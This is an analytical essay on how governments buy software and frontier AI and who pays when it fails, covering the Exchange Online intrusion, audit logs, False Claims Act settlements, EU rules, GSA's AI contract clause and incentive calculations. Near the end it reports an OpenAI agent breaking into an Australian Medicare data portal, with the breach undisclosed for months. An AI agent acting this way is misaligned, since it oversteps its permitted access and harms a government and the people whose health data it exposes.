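The State Department discovered the intrusion only because it had paid for Microsoft's more expensive G5 license, which included a log of access to each mailbox. State's security staff had used the log to write their own alerts, one of which they called "Big Yellow Taxi". On June 16, 2023, that alert went off several times. It had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day. Microsoft disabled the stolen key on June 24.

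The Commerce Department did not have G5 licenses and learned of the intrusion when Microsoft notified it on June 23. Microsoft first told the department that the hackers took data on June 21, but records it provided later showed that they had had access since June 6. Microsoft switched on the better logs for Commerce after the discovery, but it had never collected those logs for the earlier period, so Commerce could not fully assess what it had lost. British investigators had the same trouble checking Microsoft's account because the British victims also lacked the logs.

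An agency with a G5 license would not necessarily have caught the hackers. State had three years' experience with suspicious access to mailboxes, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organizations studied this log in detail. Logs help someone notice a break-in sooner, which limits the damage, but they don't prevent it.

Sellers have a commercial reason to charge for logs, since logs take up a lot of storage and many customers would never look at them. But the State Department's purchase also protected the 21 other organizations, because its call led Microsoft to find them. An agency deciding whether to pay for logs has no reason to count the benefit to others, so too few agencies will buy them. The seller is better placed to pay, because it can spread the cost over all its customers and use what one of them finds to protect the rest.

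In July 2023, a week after it disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft announced that it would give customers more logs at no extra charge. By February 2024 it was extending them to all federal agencies that used its audit service, and it doubled the standard storage period to 180 days. The Board wanted all cloud companies to go further and record every access to a customer's business data, including access by the company itself, and keep the records for at least six months at no extra charge.

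Governments did much of the other work. Commerce collected the affected devices, temporarily suspended use of the affected mailboxes and searched its network. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, re-enacted the attack to learn how to detect it. FBI agents contacted the victims individually because some had mistaken Microsoft's warnings for spam. Microsoft had to pay for its own large investigation, but its standard terms did not require it to pay for the governments' work.

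### Does Microsoft profit from weak security?

Senator Ron Wyden has made this charge most harshly. In a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft for negligence, he compared the company to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims" (Wyden, 2025). He argued that it had built a multibillion-dollar business selling security add-ons when it should have been securing its main products. Microsoft's security sales had passed $20 billion a year by early 2023.

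Wyden's main example was a 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, a hospital system. After a contractor clicked on a malicious link, hackers took control of Ascension's computer network and stole data on 5.6 million patients. They exploited RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that Windows still accepted by default, although experts had warned against it for more than a decade. Customers could change the setting, but according to Wyden most never change their defaults. Microsoft promised in October 2024 to disable RC4 but had not done so 11 months later.

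Microsoft replied that it discourages the use of RC4, which accounts for less than 0.1 percent of its traffic, but that turning it off completely would break many customers' systems. In December 2025 it said it would disable RC4 by default by mid-2026. Its concern about breaking systems is reasonable, because a hospital may suffer more from losing access to an old but vital system than from running a small risk of attack. But that concern does not explain why Microsoft took so long to warn customers plainly.

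Income from security add-ons works like the repair fee in the investment condition, because customers can respond to weak security by buying protection from the same company. That gives Microsoft a motive to neglect its main products. Wyden's word "arsonist" implies that Microsoft left faults in place to sell more add-ons, but he has no evidence of this, and neglect is enough to explain the Exchange Online case. The motive matters more when customers cannot easily leave.

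Microsoft still sells its government software in tiers. *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1* (Foley, 2026) reports that the company planned to offer agencies a new high-end package, G7, from October 1, 2026. Expensive tiers are not a problem in themselves, but an agency should check whether a tier adds useful features or only the tools needed to detect failures in the product it already bought.

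### Promises of secure development

The US government has also tried asking sellers how they write their software. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, whose network software many agencies used. President Biden responded with an executive order in May 2021. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), a memo from the White House budget director, then required agencies to use only software whose producers attested to following specified secure development practices.

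The requirement had plenty of exceptions. A company could vouch for itself unless the agency asked for an outside assessment. An agency could still buy software from a company that could not attest to a practice, provided the company described how it was reducing the risk and submitted a plan. Agencies could also request extensions and waivers. Young gave agencies a year to collect attestations for all the software covered, but the White House did not approve a common form until March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

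According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into the FAR. It withdrew the whole requirement on January 23, 2026. In the new memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides for itself whether to use the form and whether to require a seller to list the components in its software.

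Vought was right that nobody had proved the forms worked, but the claim that they were burdensome is weaker. Steve Lipner, who runs the software industry's security group SAFECode, did not find them especially burdensome. He points out in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that companies only had to state that they followed the practices, and that any company with a mature security program almost certainly followed them already. He worries that separate demands from each agency will take up time that companies could spend making software safer.

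But Lipner's defense also suggests that the form changed little at well-run companies. Any benefit would have come from less careful companies that improved their practices so they could sign honestly. Checking whether they did would have required comparing their spending or defects before and after the requirement, and the form collected data on neither.

### The price of a false promise

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false security promise to get government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees and others who know of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf, and they typically receive 15 to 30 percent of the money if they succeed. Triple damages help make up for the chance that a company won't be caught. If a company thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being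 caught, it expects to pay, on average, about the full loss.

False Claims Act cases over cybersecurity have become more common. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports that the government recovered more than $52 million through nine such settlements in fiscal year 2025, and that the annual total had more than tripled in each of the past two years. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* puts all recoveries under the Act that year at $6.8 billion, so the cybersecurity settlements still made up less than 1 percent.

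Most of these cases concern how suppliers protect government data on their own networks. In the largest recent one, the aerospace company ILC Dover agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, 2026). Honeywell Aerospace settled for about $2 million in September 2026 (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M*, 2026).

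The case against Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, is more relevant to prevention because it concerned the product's design. The government alleged that from 2016 to 2023 the company sold agencies machines with insecure software, gave its product security staff too few resources, and falsely claimed to meet security standards. Illumina paid $9.8 million, including $1.9 million to a former director who had sued, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that the company denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty.

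The settlement comes to about $1.3 million for each of those seven and a half years, roughly the cost of a handful of security engineers. A company that saved more than that by neglecting security would still have profited, apart from its legal bills and the damage to its reputation. Other companies may take the warning more seriously, since they can't count on paying so little. But the Justice Department rarely takes these cases to court, according to Hogan Lovells, so companies have few rulings they can use to estimate what a violation would cost.

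The False Claims Act also punishes sellers for lying about their security, not for having poor security. A Justice Department official, Brenna Jenny, has said the cases are "not about data breaches", Mayer Brown reports. This protects an honest company that suffers a sophisticated attack, which seems fair. But a seller can reduce its legal risk either by improving its security or by promising less. When the government required attestations, sellers had to make promises that could later be enforced. Now that attestations are optional, the government has fewer promises to enforce under the Act.

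### Europe's mandatory rules

The European Union has gone further by setting rules that sellers can't override by contract. Under the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU must assess security risks during design, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and make the default settings secure. They must provide free security updates for the product's expected life, in most cases at least five years, although a business customer can agree to pay for updates to a custom-made product. Products must also be able to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, so a seller could not reserve all such logs for premium customers.

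Companies that break the main requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. A company with €200 billion in sales could be fined up to €5 billion, which would make many improvements worthwhile even if a fine were unlikely. Companies must report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents starting in September 2026, but the design requirements do not apply until December 2027.

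The Act might not have covered the Exchange Online intrusion. It applies to a hosted service only when a product needs the service to perform one of its functions, so it may not cover software that customers use entirely through a browser. Other EU rules set security duties for cloud providers.

The EU has also revised its product liability rules. Under the new directive, software counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. Injured people can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and they can base a claim on the manufacturer's failure to supply security updates. Sellers cannot exclude this liability in a contract. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

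Governments will gain little directly from the law because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to personal property and the loss or corruption of personal data, but not the mere exposure of private emails. A patient harmed by faulty hospital software could have a strong case, but a department whose email was stolen would still have to rely on its contract.

### Have sellers spent more on prevention?

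The best evidence of a change is what Microsoft did after the Exchange Online intrusion. In November 2023 it launched the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, and in 2024 it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. By September 2024 it said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the program. It had also moved its signing keys into more secure hardware that replaces them automatically, which corrects one of the main failures behind the intrusion. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), written by a member of the Board, describes "significant effort" by Microsoft to replace outdated technology and improve basic security.

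Microsoft did not publish a comparable figure for earlier years, so it is unclear how many of those engineers were doing new work. The timing suggests that bad publicity and political pressure mattered more than contract terms, since Microsoft's standard terms limited what it owed customers. In the investment condition, V, the value of a good reputation, represents this pressure. The pressure depends on someone finding out what went wrong and publishing it. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had done that for Exchange Online.

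There is much less evidence about the other measures. Settlements show what companies paid for allegedly breaking their promises, but not what their competitors then spent on security. In 2022 the European Commission forecast that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act would cost companies about €29 billion and save far more by reducing cyberattacks, but nobody can check that forecast until the Act's main duties apply.

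AI is making it cheaper to look for faults, which lowers the cost of prevention under any contract. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could fix them. Microsoft pays the engineers who write the fixes, but an agency that runs SharePoint on its own servers has to pay to test and install each one.

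## How do governments buy frontier AI, and who bears the cost when it fails?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. As with other subscriptions, the company that runs a model normally corrects it at no extra charge, so few of these purchases resemble OCX. Agencies still have to find the model's mistakes, undo the damage and pay someone to adapt their own systems when the company changes the model.

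*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examines 1,743 US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them and could eventually spend $91.8 billion, almost 99 percent of it at the Defense Department. A growing number have firm fixed prices, though most of the potential value is in contracts that set a price for each order, and some cost-plus contracts remain. Denford and colleagues think the fixed prices show that both sides now understand the work better, but the reason may just be that agencies are buying more finished products and fewer research projects. The count includes older kinds of AI, such as image recognition, and misses any frontier model that an agency gets as part of an ordinary software subscription.

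### From $1 offers to usage fees

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots for $1, and Google's price was 47 cents per agency.

Edwards (2025) warned in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that agencies would come to depend on these companies. She also cited the Roosevelt Institute, which noted that federal workers often have to correct an AI system's mistakes on top of their normal duties. That time can cost far more than the product. If 1,000 employees each spend ten minutes a week on corrections, at $60 an hour, the agency pays about $500,000 a year. The chatbot may still be a bargain if it also saves each employee an hour a week, which is worth about $3 million a year. But the agency pays for the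 mistakes, and the company does not.

A nominal price can also make a promise to pay damages nearly worthless. If one of these deals had capped liability at a year's fees, as Microsoft's standard agreement does, the vendor would have owed at most a dollar for most claims.

By late 2026 the introductory offers were ending. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that OpenAI switched to usage fees in September and Anthropic followed on October 27. Agencies now get 40 percent off Anthropic's usage fees, with no minimum purchase. Google's 47-cent offer was due to expire on November 15, and as of late October GSA had not said what would replace it.

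Usage fees depend on the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The research firm Gartner has warned that these fees are hard to predict because suppliers don't explain clearly how they count tokens. Agencies also pay for wrong answers. Suppose the agency in the claims example uses a model to read documents at 10 cents per attempt, and staff have to rerun one in ten because the answer is obviously wrong. If every attempt has the same chance of failing, a million documents will take about 1.11 million attempts and cost about $111,000. Halving the error rate would cut the bill to about $105,000, so the supplier would lose almost $6,000 in revenue by making its model more reliable.

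This is a weak version of the fee on repairs in the investment condition, and competition can easily outweigh it. With no minimum purchase, an agency that is tired of mistakes can take its whole $111,000 to another company. Switching is easier if the agency has not built its software around one model. GSA's USAi platform lets agencies try models from several companies. It was free during a pilot with 15 agencies, but GSA planned to charge for it from fiscal year 2027, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026).

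### The Pentagon's agreements

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed other transaction agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, which limits what the department can spend but doesn't commit it to spending that much. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to develop prototypes.

Because these agreements are outside the FAR, its standard clauses on inspection, correction and disputes do not apply unless the parties include them. This flexibility can attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work, but it also means that who pays for a failure depends on the terms of each agreement. The full agreements are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies must test their models for military tasks, correct faults by a deadline or pay for damage.

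In February 2026, OpenAI made a further agreement with the Pentagon for the use of its AI on classified networks, and published parts of the agreement. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that OpenAI never identified the type of contract. The published parts mainly concern what the military may do with the model, such as a ban on intentionally using it for domestic surveillance of Americans. They do not settle who pays if the model makes a mistake in a permitted use.

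OpenAI also says it runs the model only in the cloud, where it controls access and can monitor use, and that staff with security clearances oversee the model. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks these controls may protect the public better than the contract's wording. Software can block a forbidden use immediately, while a contract dispute may take months or years. She also sees an unresolved conflict, because the Pentagon wants models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses.

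In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. GovWin argues that having so many suppliers prevents lock-in. That would be an advantage over OCX or the F-35, provided the military can move a task from one company's model to another's without rebuilding the software around it.

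| Arrangement | Contract form | Price or ceiling | Public terms on testing, correction and liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA introductory offers, from August 2025 | Government-wide agreements | $1 (OpenAI, Anthropic) or 47 cents (Google) | Announcements focused on price |
| GSA usage-based deals, from September 2026 | Government-wide agreements | For Anthropic, 40% off usage fees | GSA's new AI clause, where a contract includes it |
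| Pentagon agreements, July 2025 | Other transaction agreements | Up to $200m for each company | None; full texts secret |
| OpenAI's classified agreement, February 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Extracts on permitted uses and OpenAI's own controls |
| Classified-network agreements, May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None beyond a limit to "lawful operational purposes" |

Secrecy is easy to justify for contract details that would help an enemy, such as a model's weaknesses, but harder to justify for a warranty period or a liability cap. Congress and auditors can ask for the agreements, but secrecy keeps other agencies from seeing good terms and copying them.

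### Buying AI without a way to test it

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at four agencies and reviews 44 contracts and agreements. The purchases range from facial recognition at airports to chatbots, and GAO did not choose them to be representative. Most of the contracts were for services, which GAO considers a sensible way to buy AI because a model's accuracy can decline over time and the agency needs to keep checking it.

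Officials at every agency GAO interviewed had trouble deciding how to test AI. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined tests suitable for all AI do not yet exist. A test of whether a model can summarize a legal document shows little about whether it can read a damaged pension form, so each agency needs tests based on its own work.

Existing contracts sometimes limited what agencies could require of AI suppliers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing damage from disasters. To meet a deadline, FEMA ordered the software through an existing contract, which limited the terms it could add. It therefore could not require the supplier to test the software after the award to improve its planning features. Agencies often use existing contracts because new ones take so long to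 award. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said a new contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation can take two years.

FEMA also used a model to look for disaster damage in aerial photographs. Staff found that it was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training photographs. They told the supplier but kept no record of what they said, and FEMA then extended its use of the supplier for another 12 months. Both FEMA projects had ended by February 2026. None of the four agencies required its staff to record what they learned from buying AI, so a second office could easily have paid to discover the same fault.

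Prices were another problem. One supplier wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year for targeting software for the Army's new combat vehicle, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army refused. Officials on another Army project told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing it will need for years afterwards. An agency that has spent its budget on computing may have little left for testing.

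Some buyers improved with experience. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs Maven, a system that finds possible military targets in images for people to assess. The first Maven contracts were so vague that officials could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. Officials later added measures of model performance and gave several suppliers small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. These small contracts pay directly for prevention and let the agency reject a poor model while it still has other bidders.

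### Which federal rules require prevention?

Two memoranda from the White House budget office set the general rules for civilian agencies. The first, M-25-22, issued in April 2025, tells agencies to test AI before they buy it and to monitor it afterwards. Independent tests should use data that resembles the agency's real work and that the supplier has not seen, since a supplier that has seen the data can prepare its model for the test. The memorandum also recommends performance-based contracts and requires terms that reduce vendor lock-in.

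M-25-22 gives good advice about prevention, but much of it is optional. GAO lists testing before an award as something the memorandum encourages rather than requires. The memorandum also cannot provide funding, so agencies have to pay for testing from their own budgets and find experts to do it. It does not cover national security systems, including the Pentagon's classified networks.

The second, M-26-04, came in December 2025 and followed an order from President Trump against "woke AI". It tells agencies to buy language models that are truthful and politically neutral, and to get suppliers' documents on how the models work and how to use them. Agencies must also give users a way to report bad answers. The documents could help an agency avoid buying an unsuitable model, but the reports help only after a model has given a bad answer.

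GSA then wrote a standard clause that turns some of these aims into duties for suppliers. It published a draft in March 2026, revised it in June after industry objected, and issued the final text in late September. GSA adopted the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations, effective October 19, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when a language model is an important part of what the government is buying and handles government data. It overrides a company's own terms of service where the two conflict. Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts.

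| Provision of the GSA clause | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier must try to make the model accurate and have it admit uncertainty | Before failure | Requires "reasonable efforts", with no set accuracy |
| Access to a replacement model while the old one still works, for 30 days (major version) or 15 (minor) | Before failure | Also "reasonable efforts" |
| Government may run its own automated tests on the system its staff use | Before or after | Agency needs tests and people to run them |
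| Notice of a change that makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards | Within seven days of the supplier identifying it | Change may already be in use |
| Notice of a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours | Violation has already happened |
| Government may suspend use at any time | Usually after failure | Agency has to manage without the model |
| Supplier pays for removing the system after termination for cause | After failure | Capped at 25% of the order |

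The right to test the system that employees actually use is probably the most valuable of these. A company's model may work well by itself but badly once a contractor connects it to an agency's old database. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, recommends copying this right and trying it out during the pilot, before the buyer depends on the supplier.

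The notice of harmful changes is of limited use because the supplier's seven days to give it start only when the supplier identifies the change. Suppose the claims agency puts 5,000 documents a day through its model, and an update raises the error rate by two percentage points. If the supplier takes 14 days to notice and seven more to tell the agency, the model will have made 2,100 extra mistakes, which the agency will have to find among 105,000 documents.

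The final provision covers the cost of removing the system, not the harm it did. If an agency ends a $2 million contract because the supplier seriously breached it, and removing the system costs $1.5 million, the supplier pays at most $500,000. On a $1 contract it would pay 25 cents. The June draft also gave suppliers written notice and a chance to correct the problem before the government could terminate for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That is fair to a supplier with a fault it can fix, but a supplier that expects a second chance has less reason to prevent the first failure.

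An agency's ability to suspend its use of a model could matter more than any of the payments. If the agency pays usage fees with no minimum, it stops paying as soon as it stops using the model. A failure that halts use therefore interrupts the supplier's income, as it does when airlines pay Rolls-Royce by the flying hour. This works only if the agency notices the failure and can do without the model for a while. An agency that has moved its caseworkers to other jobs may have to keep using it.

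None of these provisions pays a supplier more for a reliable model than an unreliable one. President Trump's fixed-price order changes little because agencies already buy most access to frontier models at set rates.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to prevent harm by limiting what customers do with a model. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

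The government argues that the law should determine how the military uses AI, and that a company is a security risk if it can influence its model while the military depends on it. Anthropic argues that its Pentagon contracts never included either of the disputed uses and that the government was punishing it for its public position. One reason to let a supplier set limits is that it may know of uses for which its model is unsafe. But a limit can also stop a government from doing something lawful that it considers necessary, and voters cannot remove a company's managers.

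The courts have split over two designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes that decision as based on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Civilian agencies can buy Anthropic's models again, as the October agreement with GSA shows.

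The case is about who may limit a model's use, so it will not decide who pays when a model fails in a use both sides accept.

### Free corrections and paid adaptation

A more reliable model is worth more to all of an AI company's customers, which gives the company a stronger reason to prevent common faults than any single contract could. Raytheon had no such reason with OCX, because it built the system for one buyer.

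If the claims agency spends $100,000 on tests and finds a fault that affects 50 other agencies, those agencies benefit from the correction without paying for the tests. As with the State Department's email logs, each agency will tend to spend too little. GSA can reduce this problem by testing models centrally. It already tests the leading models for USAi, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices. Central tests still can't replace tests on an agency's own documents.

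Contractors can still profit from repairs through integration, the work of connecting a model to an agency's databases and procedures. Agencies often hire another company for this. Suppose an integrator charges $200 an hour, and each new version of the model requires 400 hours of adjusting instructions, repairing connections and checking results. With three new versions a year, the agency pays $240,000, which could easily exceed its bill for the model. Suppose also that the integrator could halve this work by building automatic tests at the start. If it bills by the hour, it would lose $120,000 a year in revenue by doing so.

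The agency can overpay in this arrangement even if no one is careless. The AI company improves its model for thousands of customers, and the integrator bills honestly for the hours it works. The agency pays to adapt to changes it did not request, and its contract may describe that work as an upgrade even when the new model made something worse.

### Models that change after acceptance

The FAR's rules on acceptance suit a product that stays the same after delivery. An agency that subscribes to a model may test one version in March and be using another by June. The March test shows little about the June version, so the agency needs to test again each time the model changes.

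How much notice an agency gets before a model is retired depends on the supplier. Zava reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model on November 30. OpenAI was due to shut down a set of model-testing tools on the same day. Customers who relied on those tools might have had to rebuild their tests just when they needed the tests to check a new model.

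The 30 days of access in GSA's clause are enough for an agency with its tests ready, but very short for one that must first hire an expert. The law firm PilieroMazza, writing about the June draft, called the requirement "far less burdensome" than the previous version. The requirement is weaker still when a contractor resells another company's model. If that company retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available.

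Testing a new model also takes a lot of work. Suppose the current model misreads 2 percent of claims documents and the new one might misread 3 percent, which would mean 10,000 more mistakes per million documents. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the agency would need a separate sample of about 3,800 documents for each version. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to establish the correct reading of a document, checking one sample takes over 600 hours. Testing both versions on the same documents would save a lot of that work, and the agency could reuse them for later versions if it kept them from the supplier.

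A test like this might cost the agency $40,000 in staff time. That is much less than the cost of 10,000 mistakes, but the price of the model doesn't include it, so an agency that compares suppliers only by their usage fees will leave it out.

### Finding out whose fault it was

In the original claims example, the agency and its supplier could argue about whether lost changes were a defect or a missing requirement, but they could find the faulty code. When a model gives a claimant the wrong answer, the cause may be the model's training, outdated documents from the agency, the integrator's search software or a badly worded question. The same question may produce a correct answer the next time.

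A single wrong answer also may not breach the contract. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will always be right, so a contract has to allow for some rate of error. If that rate is 2 percent, the agency has to show that the model exceeded it over thousands of cases, and the company can reply that the agency's cases were unusually difficult.

The GSA clause should help with some of these arguments. Contractors must provide a summary of the steps an AI system recorded, including which model handled a request and which documents it used, as far as the system performs and records those functions. With that summary, an agency could often tell whether the software had retrieved the wrong document or the model had misread the right one, but not why the model misread it. Zava notes that the clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

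A chain of contracts can make it harder for the government to recover money, even when the cause of a failure is clear. Tillipman notes that Anthropic's model reached classified networks partly through Palantir's Maven software. In such a chain, the government's rights may depend on its contract with the integrator, while the integrator's rights may depend on a separate commercial agreement with the AI company. If the AI company promised the integrator less than the integrator promised the government, the integrator must absorb the difference or charge for the risk. GSA's clause makes the main contractor responsible for carrying out the clause's terms, so the agency at least has one company to pursue.

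### The government as a small customer

Unlike most weapons makers, AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public. If a company with $20 billion in annual sales received the full $200 million from a Pentagon agreement over two years, that would be half of 1 percent of its revenue. Anthropic risked an agreement of this size rather than change its terms.

Being a small customer can help the government get ordinary reliability. Businesses also lose money when a model gives wrong answers or stops working, and the AI company has to satisfy them to keep their business. The government benefits from that pressure without paying for it.

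But the market does little for needs that only governments have. Few businesses care whether a model can read a 1970s disability form or apply a rule that affects 3,000 veterans. Suppose correcting such a fault would cost the company $1 million, and the agency pays $300,000 a year for the model. Even if the agency threatened to leave, the company would need more than three years of its payments to recover the cost, before counting the expense of running the service. The correction might save veterans far more than $1 million, but they aren't the company's customers. The agency would have to pay for the work itself or find a supplier that specializes in such cases.

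A small customer also has less influence over liability. GSA softened its clause after companies objected, and some of them would have declined to sell if it had insisted on unlimited damages. Some of the changes were reasonable, because a reseller can't promise what another company will do with its model. But the changes still leave most of the cost of a serious failure with the agency and the people it serves.

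### A breach without a contract

An AI system can also harm a government that did not buy it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the national health insurance program. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

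Australia was not OpenAI's customer for whatever the agent was doing, so no purchase contract gave it a right to early notice, a correction or compensation. It had to rely on general law, regulators and public pressure. A customer can demand notice within days, as GSA does for harmful changes and material violations, but Australia waited about three months for it.

Better purchasing terms could even leave such outsiders less protected relative to paying customers. A company that owes money when its agents harm a customer, but nothing when they harm anyone else, has more reason to test for failures that harm customers. In the investment condition, harm to outsiders reduces a company's profit only through fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. A government that wants AI companies to prevent harm to outsiders therefore has to pass laws as well as set purchasing terms.

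## Which contract terms could pay AI suppliers for prevention?

GSA's clause lets agencies test a model and stop using it, but it does not reward a supplier for making the model reliable. An agency can add terms that do, and their effect depends on how much money the supplier could lose and how much prevention reduces the chance of that loss.

### One service under three contracts

Suppose an agency pays $20 million a year for an AI service that reads benefit claims. Before launch, the supplier could spend $1 million evaluating the service and correcting the faults it finds. Without this work, there is a 50 percent chance of a failure costing the agency $10 million, so the expected cost is $5 million. With it, the chance falls to 20 percent and the expected cost to $2 million. The supplier's $1 million therefore saves the agency $3 million on average.

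The first contract gives the agency no remedy for a failure. The second gives it a service credit of 10 percent of the year's fees, or $2 million, after any failure. Under the third, the agency withholds $3 million until the service passes independent tests, and keeps the money if it does not. Assume that the supplier has a 50 percent chance of passing without the evaluation and a 90 percent chance with it, and ignore its reputation. As in the investment condition, a supplier that cares only about money will pay for the evaluation itself if

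money at stake × fall in the chance of losing it > $1 million.

| Contract | Money at stake | Chance of losing it, without and with the evaluation | Value of the evaluation to the supplier | After paying $1m for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $0 | None | $0 | −$1.0m |
| Credit of 10% of fees | $2m | 50%, 20% | $0.6m | −$0.4m |
| $3m withheld pending tests | $3m | 50%, 10% | $1.2m | $0.2m |

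Only the withheld payment gives the supplier enough financial reason to prevent failures. The credit would have to exceed $3.3 million, about 17 percent of the fees, to do the same, even if every failure earned one. If only outages earn a credit, and half of the failures are wrong answers from a system running normally, the credit would have to exceed a third of the fees.

The withheld payment gives a supplier reason to run the evaluation only if doing so raises its chance of passing by more than 33 percentage points. A supplier that already has an 80 percent chance can gain at most $600,000, so it will skip the evaluation. Retakes also weaken the incentive. If the agency allows three attempts, each with new cases, a supplier with a 50 percent chance on each attempt has an 87.5 percent chance of passing at least once, so the evaluation is worth only about $370,000 to it. An agency that allows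 retakes should ask what the supplier corrected between attempts.

### Buying the tests

The agency could also pay for the evaluation itself. Under the contract with no remedy, that would save it $2 million on average. Under the service-credit contract, it would save $1.4 million, because it would also collect $600,000 less in credits. Under the third contract, it would not need to pay, because the supplier would. If the evaluation is priced separately, the agency can see the results before it commits the full $20 million. GAO reports that GSA is testing the reliability of several AI products before awarding multi-year contracts for its USAi platform. The Department of Veterans Affairs bought a tool to look for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. It retired the tool in January 2023, before it entered production, after officials found that it did not improve on existing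 methods enough to justify the extra cost.

A supplier paid to test its own system has little reason to look hard for faults, so it is better for the agency to hire someone else to run the tests. The agency also needs people who can decide what to test. Officials working on an automated system for veterans' claims told GAO that they struggled to write criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical experts. A separate budget line for testing is also easy to cut, as executives on Canada's Phoenix pay system showed when they canceled their trial.

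Withholding money until the service passes its tests may deter the bidders that the agency most wants to avoid, because suppliers already know something about their products' weaknesses. If the agency withholds $3 million for three months, a good supplier loses about $60,000 in interest at 8 percent, while a supplier with an even chance of failing expects to lose $1.5 million. But the agency must be willing to keep the money. If it only delays payment by six months, as the F-35 program delays part of Lockheed's, failing the tests costs the supplier $120,000 in interest.

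### The European Union's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) gives public buyers terms to attach to a contract. It is a working document, not the Commission's official position, and it follows the EU's AI Act. The terms require the supplier to test the system before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance. If the buyer asks, the supplier must also test it in the buyer's environment, which could reveal problems with old databases that a laboratory test would miss.

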